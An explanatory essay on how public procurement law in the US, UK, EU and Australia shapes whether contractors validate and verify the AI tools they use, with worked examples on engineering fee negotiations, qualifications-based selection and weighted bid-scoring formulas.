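# How public procurement rules shape the safety of AI that contractors use

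## How a public contract reaches the AI a supplier uses

In public procurement, governments buy goods, services and construction work from private firms. A department may hire an engineering firm to design a bridge, an accounting firm to audit a program, or a consultancy to write a policy report. Because the money is public, procurement law governs how officials choose the firm, what the contract must contain and how they pay for the result. The firms increasingly use AI to do the work. *PPN 017* (2025), a British government policy note for public buyers, describes AI as "increasingly prevalent" in the delivery of services that are not themselves AI services.

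An agency sees a supplier's bid and later its finished work, such as a report or drawings, but seldom the tools used to produce them. Any influence it has over how carefully the supplier uses AI therefore comes through the contract and the competition for it. Most of the rules governing both are much older than generative AI.

### Who writes the rules

The main rulebook for US federal purchases is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which fills Parts 1 to 53 of Title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources*, 2023). A council of the big purchasing agencies and the White House procurement office maintains it, and agencies add their own supplements. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues invitations to bid under the FAR, the health department's supplement and its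 own office's standard procedures (CDC, *Contracting Process*). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also sends agencies memoranda on particular subjects, including AI.

The FAR is being completely rewritten. The council began posting replacement texts in 2025, and nearly all agencies adopted them as "deviations", or authorized departures from the regulation in force. In June 2026 OMB (2026) announced the first formal proposals to make the new wording permanent. By late September the council had issued eight of the twelve proposed rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), with comments on the second batch due on October 19. These agencies already buy under the new text, though the final rules may change it.

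State law governs what states, cities and counties buy. Many of them save effort through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that others can adopt without a competition of their own. The drawback, as Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari point out in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), is that a single set of terms can bind many jurisdictions at once. If the first state's contract doesn't address AI, neither do the contracts of the jurisdictions that adopt it.

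Britain's Procurement Act 2023 applies to purchases that began on or after February 24, 2025. In the European Union, Directive 2014/24/EU sets common rules for larger public contracts, which each member state implements through its own laws. Australia's federal agencies follow the Commonwealth Procurement Rules, and the country's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on AI that agencies can use and adapt.

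### From requirement to payment

A purchase begins when an agency works out what it needs and writes it down as a requirement. This is the agency's earliest chance to affect a supplier's AI, and the easiest to overlook. The agency can require a named engineer to recheck every calculation, or require the supplier to show test results for any AI tool it relies on. If the agency specifies only the result it wants, as US policy often encourages, the supplier chooses the method, including whether and how to use AI.

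Next the agency publishes a solicitation inviting offers. In 2023 US agencies generally had to post one on the federal website SAM.gov for any contract above $25,000. The solicitation sets out what the agency wants, how to apply, how the agency will choose among offers and when replies are due. The agency can also use it to ask bidders to disclose their use of AI, and must use it to announce anything it means to reward. *FAR Overhaul – Part 15*, the replacement text for negotiated purchases, requires the request for proposals to state every factor that will affect the award and the factors' relative importance. An official who decides after opening the proposals that careful checking of AI should count would have to amend the request.

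When agencies evaluate proposals, Part 15 requires them to consider price in nearly every competition, quality through at least one other factor, and normally past performance. A bidder's use of AI can matter at this stage even without an AI-specific rule. Part 15 defines a "weakness" as a flaw in a proposal that raises the risk of unsuccessful performance, and evaluators could plausibly count a plan to rely on unchecked AI output as one if it bears on a factor in the request. They can do so only if the proposal mentions the AI.

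The agency then awards the contract, usually to a single firm, once it is satisfied that the firm is "responsible", meaning fit to do business with. The contract's clauses take effect on award and are the agency's most direct means of control over the supplier. A clause can forbid a tool, require the agency's consent to use it, or require the supplier to check its output. Australia's model clauses for service contracts combine consent with checking, according to the law firm JWS (2025). The supplier may pass work to subcontractors that have no contract with the agency. A clause about AI reaches them only if the main contractor must repeat it in its subcontracts, a duty procurement lawyers call a flow-down.

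Agency staff supervise the work through tasks that, according to the Congressional Research Service, usually include meeting after the award, monitoring performance, changing the contract and handling invoices. An agency that learns partway through that its supplier has started to use AI can negotiate a change to the contract. If the contract includes an audit right, which is the power to inspect the supplier's records, systems or staff, the agency can also find out what the supplier did with the tool. US contracting officers, who have authority to sign and change federal contracts, already have to state in a request for proposals when they need access to a bidder's records. But that provision concerns cost and pricing data, not records such as logs of AI prompts.

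The last step is acceptance, the agency's formal decision that the deliverable (the report, design, code or service the contract requires) meets the contract. Acceptance usually triggers payment, so the threat of refusing it is strong, but it works only against errors that the reviewer notices. AI errors can be hard to notice because, as *PPN 017* explains, language models can produce statements, facts or references that look plausible but are false. A reviewer who has two weeks to read a 200-page report will catch only some of them.

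### The AI an agency buys and the AI a supplier uses

Public contracts can involve AI in two ways. Supplied AI is a system that the agency buys or that its staff use under the contract. *PPN 017* gives the example of a new video-conferencing service for a department's offices, which may include automatic transcription or live translation. Internal AI use is a contractor's use of AI tools to produce its work, without the agency receiving the tools. For example, a consultant might have a chatbot summarize forty studies for a chapter of a government report, and the department would receive only the chapter.

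Australia's model clauses, published in March 2025, deal separately with services in which the seller may use AI and with bespoke AI systems built for the buyer, according to *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's own lawyers. A further set, for software with AI built in, was still in preparation when the law firm Mallesons wrote its guide, *The DTA's model AI clauses*.

Most other rules concern AI that contractors supply. The clearest case is OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which tells US agencies how to buy AI. It applies to AI systems and services "acquired by or on behalf of" agencies and expressly excludes AI "used incidentally by a contractor", such as AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract neither directs nor requires it. The consultant's chatbot fits that description well.

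There are two partial exceptions. Where a contractor's AI handles personal information held by the federal government, agencies must have policies and contract terms that protect privacy. A paragraph in the memorandum also acknowledges that suppliers will increasingly use AI where the government does not expect it, and tells agencies to consider whether a given solicitation should require suppliers to disclose their use of AI, but it imposes no duty to test the tool or check its output.

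The Interior Department's policy also covers the AI that the department buys in more detail than the AI that suppliers choose to use. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) sets out procedures for every stage from planning to contract terms. Evaluators should test AI products before award as far as feasible, and suppliers should meet performance standards before they release a new version, or go back to the old one. Only one sentence, in the passage on scope, covers AI that suppliers use without being asked, and it advises purchasing teams to consider requiring disclosure.

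European guidance also focuses on governments' own purchases of AI. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* is written for British departments considering AI for their own services. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells notes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the European Commission developed its model clauses for pilot use in purchases of AI.

Several things probably explain why the rules focus on AI that agencies buy rather than AI that contractors use. When an agency buys an AI system, its officials will use it on citizens, and much of the worry about government AI concerns decisions on benefits, policing or housing. Buying a system also raises commercial problems that purchasing officials know from ordinary software, such as dependence on one vendor or the vendor's reuse of government data. The US statute behind M-25-22, the Advancing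 American AI Act, also directed OMB to address contracts for acquiring AI. When agencies buy a design or a report, they have traditionally paid for the result and let the firm decide how to produce it.

The division does not correspond closely to danger. OMB classes AI as "high-impact" if, among other things, its output is the main basis for decisions with a significant effect on human life or critical infrastructure. An engineering firm's tool for sizing a dam spillway affects both. But if the firm uses the tool by its own choice, the purchase does not go through the high-impact screening that M-25-22 requires.

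Governments that pay attention to the AI their suppliers provide have not always secured strong contract terms. Kim and Kesari examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

### Validation and verification

"Checking the AI" can mean validation or verification. Validation is testing in advance whether a tool performs well enough on the task it will be used for. Verification is checking a particular output before anyone relies on it.

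Take an engineering firm that designs the drainage for a new public depot and has an AI tool draft the calculation. A common formula for small sites, the rational method, estimates the peak flow of stormwater as

Q = C × i × A

where Q is the flow in cubic feet per second, C the share of rain that runs off the surface, i the rainfall intensity in inches per hour and A the area in acres. The site covers 20 acres, most of it roof and asphalt, so C should be about 0.7. The design storm brings 4 inches an hour. The right answer is 0.7 × 4 × 20, or 56 cubic feet per second. Suppose the tool takes C as 0.3, a reasonable value for a leafy suburb. It gets 24. The arithmetic is correct and the page looks tidy, but the firm would be laying pipes for less than half the water.

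To validate the tool, the firm would have first run it on, say, 200 old projects whose answers its engineers had already confirmed. Perhaps it gets 194 of them right, and the six failures are all sites with a mixture of paved and open ground. The firm might then allow the tool only on simple sites, or tell staff to enter C by hand. But the firm can't tell from a 97% success rate whether the tool got the depot right. Somebody has to verify that calculation by comparing C with the site plan, looking up the rainfall figure in the official tables and working the sum again.

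A reviewer verifying a tool's output tends to read less closely after passing fifty correct calculations in a row, and an engineer who checks one job at a time may never notice that the tool keeps failing on the same type of site. Validation goes out of date when the vendor changes the underlying model. Interior's requirement on new versions addresses that problem for AI the department buys, but when a contractor uses a tool internally, the contractor has to notice the change and repeat the test.

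A firm pays for validation once for each version of a tool and can spread the cost over many contracts, but verification takes an engineer's hours on every job. A firm can easily skip either without the client knowing, at least until rain exposes an error.

### Three ways to choose the winner

Whether a firm can recover those costs depends partly on how the agency awards the contract. Three methods matter most.

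Under qualifications-based selection (QBS), an agency ranks firms on their competence and then negotiates a price with the best one, turning to the next only if the two cannot agree. *FAR Overhaul – Part 36* requires US federal agencies to choose architects and engineers by such a ranking. ACEC (2026), an association of engineering firms, stresses that price plays no part until the ranking is complete.

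In a best-value tradeoff, an agency weighs price against quality and may pay more for a better proposal. Part 15 requires that the expected benefits of the more expensive proposal merit the additional cost, so a bidder has to persuade the evaluators that its checks on AI are worth paying for.

Under lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) rules, an agency sets a minimum standard and gives the contract to the cheapest bid that meets it. A bidder gets no credit for exceeding the minimum, so its checks on AI help it win only if the minimum requires them.

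## Choosing engineers on qualifications instead of price

The Brooks Act of 1972 made qualifications-based selection the rule for hiring federal architects and engineers. A firm can't win by being the cheapest, so it has no reason to cut its checks on AI to underbid a rival. Agencies negotiate price after ranking the firms, and those talks still matter for AI because engineers' fees depend largely on hours, which AI reduces.

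### The steps of a selection

The agency must first publicly announce what it needs. Firms respond with a statement of qualifications on Standard Form 330. Part I covers a firm's qualifications for that contract, and Part II covers the firm in general. Agencies encourage firms to update Part II every year.

An evaluation board reads the statements. Under Part 36 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, its members must collectively have experience of architecture, engineering, construction and government purchasing. They are normally government professionals, though an agency's procedures may allow private practitioners to serve. The board must hold discussions with at least three firms about their concepts and the different methods they might use. It then writes a report that recommends at least three firms in order of preference.

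The agency head, or an official acting for the head, makes the final choice. This official may put a different firm first but must explain why in writing, and may not add a firm to the list. The contracting officer then negotiates with the top firm. If they can't agree on a fair and reasonable contract, the officer must formally end the talks and turn to the next firm. If talks with every firm on the list fail, the officer must reject them all and start again. For smaller contracts, an agency may use the board's report as the final list or let the board's chair do the evaluation alone.

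GAO, the congressional audit office that also hears bidders' protests, ruled on one such selection in *Michael Baker-International Stantec JV* (2026). In July 2025 the US Army Corps of Engineers announced that it wanted about five firms to share up to $200 million of design work over five years in its Northwestern Division. Sixteen firms sent statements. The board picked seven for interviews and dropped the firm it had ranked tenth, which protested.

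Congress later extended the method to state and local programs run with federal money, covering highways and airports in 1987 and water infrastructure in 2014, according to ACEC's *Comments to Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025). The highway rule is in Part 172 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations (23 CFR 172). States could use their own alternatives, such as best-value awards, on federally aided road work until a law ended that option on November 30, 2005, according to *Brooks Act*, a guide from Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT). State and local agencies must now use QBS for this work, except for small purchases and for planning studies not directly connected to a construction project.

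### What the rewrite took out

The older Part 36 listed five things that every agency had to consider when ranking firms:

1. professional qualifications
2. specialized experience and technical competence
3. capacity to meet the schedule
4. past performance on comparable projects
5. familiarity with the area

The replacement text has no such list. Boards still look for the "most highly qualified" firms, but each agency decides what that means.

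In letters to the White House procurement office in September and October 2025, ACEC objected that the new FAR had no common list of selection criteria. The Brooks Act requires agency heads to publish their criteria, so without a common list each agency would have to write its own, and firms would have to tailor their forms to each one. ACEC was more worried that agencies would take the freedom to set their own criteria as permission to treat cost as a sign of quality, or even to score it. The October letter added that the government's companion guide to the new FAR didn't fill the gap, and that contracting officers tend to consult the FAR rather than statutes or guides.

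The fear that price will influence the choice of engineers seems somewhat overstated. The current text still requires contracting officers to hire architects and engineers by negotiation under the Part 36 procedure, which has no step where price could affect the ranking. But the text expressly forbids considering price only for projects that combine design and construction in one contract. For other projects, an officer has to infer the ban from the order of the steps or know the statute.

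ACEC's complaint about mixed contracts may matter more for AI. The old text required officers to use QBS when a contract combined engineering with other services and the work mainly called for a licensed engineer. The new text omits this rule, so a contract for flood modeling, data analysis and some design could more easily go to a competition that scores price. Firms are likely to use plenty of AI on that kind of work.

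### Which text applies now

Part 36 has two versions, and a third is on the way. The codified regulation was still the old version early this year. CustomsMobile's *Subpart 36.6—Architect-Engineer Services*, a copy of the federal rules last checked in February 2026, still includes the section on selection criteria. In practice, agencies already work from the deviation text. For example, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 36* requires defense contracting officers to use it from February 1, 2026.

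The permanent version is still a proposal. The FAR Council published it on September 18, 2026, and has set no date for a final rule, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The firm warns in its running summary, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), that the proposals in this phase go further than the deviations. On the last day for comments, ACEC again urged the council to restore explicit selection criteria, according to Targeted News Service, so the proposal evidently doesn't bring back the old list.

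For a new federal design contract in December 2026, the officer will almost always follow the deviation text and the Brooks Act, which takes precedence over it. Older purchases stay under the older rules. Wiley Rein points out in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* that one contractor may have contracts under all three versions. The Corps ran its Northwestern competition under the original subpart, with the five criteria in descending order of importance, and the resulting contracts will last five years.

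### Where checks on AI could count

A firm that tests its tools could present the evidence under almost any of the traditional criteria. The firm in the drainage example could use its trial on 200 old projects, and the limits it set afterward, to show technical competence. Under professional qualifications, it could name the engineer who reworks each calculation. A record of few design errors would belong under past performance, and hours reserved for review would belong under capacity. MnDOT's listed factors for federally aided highways include "proposed project management techniques", which would cover a plan for checking AI output.

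The discussions may be a better place than the form to examine a firm's AI tools. The board has to compare the firms' methods, and some of its members know engineering. They can ask which tools a firm uses, how it tested them and what it does when the vendor changes the model. A vague answer should worry them. A firm that can describe the sites on which its tool fails probably understands the tool.

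But no rule requires a board to bring up AI, and Part 36 doesn't mention it. The standard form doesn't even cover all the old criteria. ACEC noted that it omits a firm's capacity to finish on time, which agencies had to consider for years. Firms also have reason not to mention AI. A firm that reports six failures in 200 trials may look worse than a competitor that ran no trials and leaves AI out of its statement.

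An agency that wants AI validation to count should put it in the announcement, because boards have to follow the published criteria. GAO upheld part of the protest against the Corps because the board had not evaluated experience in the way the announcement described. If a board gave credit for AI validation that the announcement didn't cover, a losing firm could challenge the ranking on similar grounds. Once validation is a published criterion, a firm that has done it can protest if the board ignores that work.

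Clients have shown little interest in this. The best evidence on their attitudes is ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026). The institute interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, AI consultancies, insurance and law, and licensing bodies. It chose them for their experience with AI and warned that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession. With so few people spread over six groups, only a handful came from public owners. The institute also disclosed that it used AI tools to help analyze the findings and draft the text. Part 36 does not require bidders to disclose this.

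The owners showed little concern about whether engineers use AI. "I care whether the answer is right," one told the institute. That makes sense for a client who can tell, but the faulty drainage calculation would look fine to most clients. A client who asks only about the answer doesn't find out that the tool fails on sites with mixed ground, or that nobody tested it on such sites.

A couple of interviewees said that some owners have started to put AI terms into engineering contracts, on matters such as acceptable uses, disclosure and approval. Caltrans, California's transportation department, has an AI form for its engineering contracts. But several participants thought that managers underestimate how much AI their employees already use, often public tools that the firm has never approved. A firm could therefore send the board an honest but inaccurate statement about its AI.

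### The fee talks

After the ranking, the top firm and the contracting officer settle the scope of the work and then the price. Part 36 requires the agency to prepare its own estimate of what the services should cost, based on a detailed analysis of the requirements. For contracts above the small-purchase threshold, the officer must have the estimate before talks begin. These estimates usually list the tasks, the hours each should take and the hourly rates.

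AI disturbs this arithmetic. Engineering firms have historically earned their revenue largely from the time their work takes, as ACEC Research Institute notes, and its interviewees wondered how firms should price tasks that now need fewer hours. Take a design job with invented but plausible numbers, at $150 an hour for everyone:

| | Drafting and calculation | Review | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 hours | 100 hours | $60,000 |
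| The firm's proposal with AI | 120 hours | 140 hours | $39,000 |
| The agency's estimate with AI | 120 hours | 40 hours | $24,000 |

The firm wants more review than before because it trusts the drafts less. The agency's estimator accounts for AI shortening the drafting but still allows one hour of review for every three of drafting. Both sides agree on the drafting hours, so the whole $15,000 gap comes from review. If they settle halfway, the firm gives up 50 hours of review and still delivers every drawing in the contract.

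Qualifications-based selection (QBS) gives the firm some protection in negotiations. The officer has no competitor's lower price to cite and must formally end negotiations before approaching another firm, so the firm can explain why AI drafts need closer reading without immediately being undercut. The officer still has more bargaining power if the firm needs the work, because the next firm on the list is available.

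A generous fee wouldn't guarantee the review either. Suppose the agency's estimator doesn't account for AI and still allows $60,000. The firm could then pay for all 260 hours in its own plan and have $21,000 left over, but under a fixed price it would keep even more by skipping the review. Federal policy is moving toward fixed prices. By July 2026, the FAR Council had revised its text on contract types to carry out an executive order that favors fixed-price contracts, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

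The agency can reduce this risk by listing verification as a separate task in the scope, with named reviewers and its own hours, so that both sides can at least see any cut to checking. Part 36 lets the contracting officer identify a specialized task during negotiations and disclose the agency's cost figures for it, to the extent that this helps the two sides reach a fair price. No rule requires officers to treat verification this way.

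Federal law also caps the fee. The long-standing cap for designs, plans, drawings and specifications is 6% of the estimated construction cost, or $600,000 on a $10 million depot. ACEC is lobbying to extend a "fee cap increase" to civil works and other civilian projects, which suggests that the higher cap covers only military work and that 6% still applies to the rest.

The ceiling depends on the cost of construction, so it doesn't drop when AI shortens the design work. As drafting hours fall, the fee drops further below the ceiling, and the agency can legally pay for more review. The pressure to cut checking therefore comes mainly from the hour-by-hour estimate. The ceiling could still limit checking on a small, complicated project whose design fee was already close to it, because the firm couldn't add the cost of testing its tools.

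### What the research on QBS covers

The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) told the White House that research had "conclusively documented" better results in cost, schedule, risk and innovation under qualifications-based selection (QBS). It mentioned university studies but cited only a 2022 study by its own research institute. ACEC has a direct interest in the result because it represents nearly 5,500 engineering firms, which prefer not to compete on price.

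Projects with and without QBS are also hard to compare because federal agencies must use QBS for engineering, and since 2005 so must states and localities on most federally aided road work. The projects without it therefore come from elsewhere, such as private clients or locally funded work, and differ from federal projects in size, supervision and how well the client defined the job. Some of the advantage may come from the clients rather than the method. Choosing a better designer still plausibly leads to fewer surprises on site, but "conclusively" is too strong a word for this evidence.

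This research provides very little direct evidence about AI. Studies of cost growth and delay measure outcomes of a whole project, not whether the designers verified their calculations. Fewer change orders during construction could be an indirect sign of careful checking, since design errors cause some change orders. A study from 2022 also can't have captured much use of generative AI, because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

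One of ACEC's figures does support paying for review. The association puts architectural and engineering services at about 2% of a facility's lifetime cost. If that is roughly right, a building that costs $50 million over its life includes about $1 million of design. Raising the design budget by a tenth to pay for more checking would add $100,000, or 0.2% of the lifetime cost, and digging up and replacing a single undersized drainage system could cost more than that. Cutting review hours, by contrast, immediately lowers the price of the design contract, which is the only figure discussed in the fee talks.

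### Responsible charge and the standard of care

Engineers also have professional duties, whatever the contract requires. A licensed engineer who signs and seals a design must be in responsible charge of it, which means directing the work and understanding it. The work must also meet the legal standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful engineer would have done in the same circumstances. If the engineer falls short, a client who suffers a loss can sue, and the licensing board can take action.

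Under Part 36 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may hire only firms legally permitted to practice architecture or engineering, and most design contracts must contain a clause on designers' registration. If a design error forces a change to the construction contract, the contracting officer must assess the designer's liability, with technical and legal advice. The officer must try to recover the money if the amount exceeds the cost of pursuing it, and must record the reasons for the decision in the contract file.

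In *Policy Statement 573*, adopted in July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers holds that AI cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer and "cannot be held accountable", so the civil engineer must remain responsible. The statement is a professional society's position, not a rule, and it gives no guidance on how an engineer should test a tool or check its output.

The licensing officials whom the ACEC Research Institute interviewed went further, saying that an engineer can't satisfy responsible charge just by reading the finished drawings. The engineer must take a meaningful part in the work throughout and know enough to evaluate an AI-assisted analysis independently. An engineer who met that test on the depot would know the site was mostly asphalt and would question a runoff coefficient of 0.3. The institute advises firms to validate AI tools before using them widely and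 to monitor them as the models change, but firms can ignore this advice.

Responsible charge probably protects the public better than anything in the selection rules, because it makes a named person responsible who can lose a license. But it works mainly after something has gone wrong. The recovery rule in Part 36 applies when an error is found during construction and forces a change. But a contractor could build the depot's undersized pipes exactly as drawn, and the error might go unnoticed until the first serious storm, perhaps years after final payment.

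The standard of care is weak in a different way because it follows ordinary practice. If few firms validate their AI tools, a firm that doesn't can argue that it behaved like its peers. Lawyers and insurers in the interviews said liability comes from failing to review AI output properly, not from using AI in itself. That gives firms more reason to verify each result than to test the tool beforehand. Some participants expected the standard to shift as AI spreads, until a court might ask why a firm had not used an AI tool to check its engineers' work.

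Both safeguards also depend on engineers who can recognize a wrong answer. Young engineers have traditionally learned this by working through routine calculations and checking drawings under supervision, which are among the first tasks that firms hand to AI. One public owner told the institute that the greatest long-term risk was professionals losing the expertise to notice AI's inaccuracies, rather than the inaccuracies themselves. An agency that ranks firms on qualifications could ask how they still train people to do this work by hand, though Part 36 leaves that decision to the agency as well.

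## Scoring bids on quality and price

The Brooks Act protects architects and engineers from price competition, but most other government contractors have no such protection. When an agency buys an audit, a software project or a policy study, it normally sees every bidder's price before choosing a winner. A firm that pays people to check its AI must recover that cost in its price, so the checking helps it win only if the evaluators give credit for it.

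### How US agencies trade price against quality

In a best-value tradeoff, the agency chooses the evaluation factors and decides how much each one matters. Under Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, the request for proposals must state whether the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, about equal to it or significantly less important. Percentages are optional, so a bidder knows roughly how much quality counts but can't calculate how much credit it would get for adding a second reviewer.

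Evaluators record each proposal's strengths, weaknesses and risks, and usually sum them up in a label. In the competition at issue in GAO's *DAS Federal, LLC* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, rated bidders as deserving high, some or low confidence. These labels are only a guide, and the official who makes the final choice must compare the proposals themselves and explain in writing why any extra quality is worth the extra money. The explanation doesn't need to put a dollar value on that quality.

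An agency can lose a bid protest if it explains its choice too vaguely. PubKGroup's *How Did the Agency Flub this Best-Value Tradeoff?* describes an Air Force award that rested on little more than a mechanical comparison of numerical scores, and GAO upheld the protest against it. At the Department of Agriculture, a contracting officer praised the winner's "technical expertise" and "unique innovative processes" without explaining either. PubKGroup reports that GAO found this too general to justify the choice. An official who paid extra for a firm's "responsible use of AI" would need to name the checks and say what errors they would prevent.

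Negotiations can also work against checking. If the request promised credit for exceeding a minimum, Part 15 lets the contracting officer tell a bidder that its proposal would be more competitive if it removed the excess and lowered its price. For example, if a firm offered two reviewers where the request required one, the officer could suggest dropping the second. The permanent text may change these talks. In *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, Wiley Rein expects Part 15 to be among the proposals with the biggest effects on contractors, partly because it significantly revises communications with bidders.

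An agency that cares a great deal about quality can also rank proposals on quality alone and take the best one, provided its price is fair and reasonable. This is similar to the method for hiring engineers. Under it, a firm with costly AI checks doesn't have to match a cheaper rival's price. The agency must decide in advance that it will not trade quality for price.

### Lowest price, and where agencies may use it

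Under lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) rules, even a firm's past performance is graded pass or fail. Congress restricted the method in a 2018 defense law, and a rule published in January 2021, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2021), added the limits to the FAR. A civilian agency may use LPTA only if it can describe its minimum requirements fully and clearly, expects to need little or no subjective judgment, and would gain little or nothing from a proposal that exceeded the minimum. The contracting officer must record the justification. Officers must also avoid the method as far as practicable for information technology, audits, health care and other knowledge-based professional services, which include much of the work where contractors use generative AI. The Defense Department has similar limits under a separate law.

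The condition about exceeding the minimum is hard to meet when a contractor uses AI to write a report, because an agency would nearly always benefit from a more careful check for invented references. But the phrase "as far as practicable" gives officers some discretion, and an officer who hasn't thought about AI may see no value in the extra checking.

The minimum quality standard could require a qualified person to trace every cited source and redo every calculation. Each bidder would then have to include the cost of this work in its price, but it would look for the cheapest reviewer who met the standard.

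### Weighted formulas in Britain and the European Union

British and European buyers often compare bids using numerical scores. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, the contract goes to the "most advantageous tender". The buyer must explain how it will assess bids and show how much each criterion matters, using percentage weights, a ranking or some other description. Article 67 of the EU's Directive 2014/24 normally requires weights, which may be given as ranges, and allows a ranking only when weights are impossible for objective reasons.

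The law leaves the formula for price to the buyer. A common one gives the cheapest bid full marks and the others proportionately fewer:

Score = quality weight × quality points + price weight × 100 × lowest price / bid price

In an invented example, bid A costs £1.00 million and earns 70 quality points out of 100. Bid B costs £1.12 million because it includes £120,000 for verifying AI output, and it earns 85 quality points. A gets 100 price points and B gets 100 × 1.00 / 1.12, or 89.3.

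| Quality weight | Score of A | Score of B | Winner | Highest price at which B would at least tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.0 | 88.0 | A | £1.07 million |
| 40% | 88.0 | 87.6 | A | £1.11 million |
| 50% | 85.0 | 87.1 | B | £1.18 million |
| 60% | 82.0 | 86.7 | B | £1.29 million |

B leads by 15 points on quality and trails by 10.7 on price. The bids tie at a quality weight of 10.7 / (15 + 10.7), or about 42%, and B wins at any higher weight.

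If the evaluators can't see the verification, perhaps because no question covers it, they may give both bids 70 points for quality. B then loses at every quality weight below 100% and ties at 100%, because it still trails by 10.7 points on price and has no quality advantage to offset that. If a buyer raised the weight from 40% to 90% to encourage careful work, B would still lose. A firm that foresaw this would have a reason to leave out the verification.

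Under lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) rules, A, the cheaper bid, wins whenever both bids meet the minimum requirements, even if the evaluators value B's verification. B can win only if those requirements include verification and A doesn't offer it.

The formula measures every price against the lowest one, so a losing bid can change the winner. At a quality weight of 40%, A beats B by less than half a point. If a third firm bids £0.80 million and earns only 30 quality points, it scores 72.0, A falls to 76.0 and B falls to 76.9. B now wins, even though the third bid comes last. A firm preparing its bid doesn't know the lowest price, so it can only estimate how much extra it can charge for verification. A buyer can avoid this by measuring prices against a fixed benchmark that it publishes in advance.

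### A scoring rule as a price list

Economists call a competition like this a scoring auction. Yeon-Koo Che set out the basic theory in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), with US defense purchasing partly in mind. In Che's model, each firm offers a price and a level of quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a rule it announces beforehand. An offer's score is the value the rule assigns to its quality, minus its price.

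The rule then in effect sets a price for each quality improvement, and a firm adds the improvement if that price is more than the improvement costs, whatever the firm expects its rivals to do. The British formula works in roughly the same way. Suppose quality counts for 50% and the buyer gives three quality points for an independent second reviewer. If the lowest price is £1.00 million, a bidder at that price could add the reviewer, charge about £31,000 more and keep the same total score. It would include a reviewer that costs £20,000 but not one that costs £40,000.

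The price list also shows why a token question about AI achieves little. If AI checks account for 5% of the quality marks, a bidder can gain at most five quality points, worth about £53,000 at the same weights. B's £120,000 plan wouldn't pay for itself even with full marks. A buyer who wants that much checking has to give it more marks or make it a requirement.

Che also found that a buyer does best by committing to a rule that rewards quality somewhat less than the buyer values it. If the rule rewarded quality at its full value, firms that can produce quality cheaply would keep much of the difference as profit. Rewarding it less makes them compete harder, though the buyer gets somewhat lower quality. Giving AI checks a modest weight could therefore be a sensible bargaining strategy, but an agency that gives them no weight because it has never thought about AI isn't following that strategy.

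In *Properties of Scoring Auctions* (2008), John Asker and Estelle Cantillon extended the theory to firms that differ in several ways at once. For example, one firm may draft cheaply and review expensively, while another does the opposite. They showed that a scoring auction serves the buyer better than several common alternatives, including a price-only competition with a minimum quality standard (essentially LPTA) and a "beauty contest", in which suppliers bid without knowing the buyer's scoring rule. A US tradeoff falls somewhere between a scoring auction and a beauty contest, because bidders know which factors matter more but not how much extra the official will pay for better quality.

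US buyers can publish that rate. In its reissued procedures for choosing suppliers, the Department of Defense (2016) included a method called value adjusted total evaluated price, in which the request for proposals states the dollar value of better performance. If a bidder offers that performance, evaluators subtract its value from the bidder's price, but only to compare bids. An agency could, for example, take $50,000 off the evaluated price of a proposal in which an independent team reworks every AI-assisted calculation.

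These results depend on the buyer being able to observe quality and enforce the firm's promises. A buyer can do this for the speed of a truck, but it is much harder to observe whether a firm reads AI drafts closely. A firm could earn points for promising to do so and then skip the reading.

### Only published criteria count

Buyers also have to publish their scoring criteria before bids arrive. US evaluators must judge proposals solely on the factors in the request, and EU law has a similar rule. In the *Lianakis* case, a Greek town seeking consultants published three criteria, but its committee didn't set their weights (60%, 20% and 20%) until it was assessing the bids. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that a buyer can't apply weights or sub-criteria that it hasn't already disclosed to bidders.

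In the CMS competition for a contractor to run a training system for health care inspectors, CMS asked bidders to describe similar work they had done under a factor called corporate experience. Evaluators marked DAS Federal down under that factor because its answer lacked a formal risk matrix and didn't match its proposed metrics to the program's targets. The contract went to a rival whose price was about $3.2 million higher. GAO upheld the protest in July 2026, partly because CMS hadn't told bidders in its request to propose a risk matrix or metrics in that part of their submission, and recommended that CMS evaluate the bids again. An agency would probably lose a protest in the same way if it marked a firm down for omitting an AI validation report under a factor that covered only past work.

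Telling bidders about a requirement in conversation isn't enough either. The law firm Pillsbury describes a protest by Markon, which bid for support work at the Central Intelligence Agency. The agency gave firms oral instructions in one-on-one meetings before the competition, left them out of the final request, and then used them to reject Markon's proposed savings. GAO upheld the protest in December 2025. An official who tells an industry meeting that people must check all AI output has to write that in the request too.

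Evaluators have some latitude, as GAO's *TechGlobal, Inc* (2026) shows. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wanted computer support for the office that makes the country's nautical charts. TechGlobal quoted $4.21 million, and NOAA rated it "High Confidence". Reston Consulting Group quoted $4.88 million, about 16% more, and NOAA rated it "High End of High Confidence". NOAA chose Reston because it had a detailed approach to keeping the office's cloud plan up to date and proposed using Google's Gemini AI to keep help-desk procedures current. TechGlobal protested that the request had never mentioned AI.

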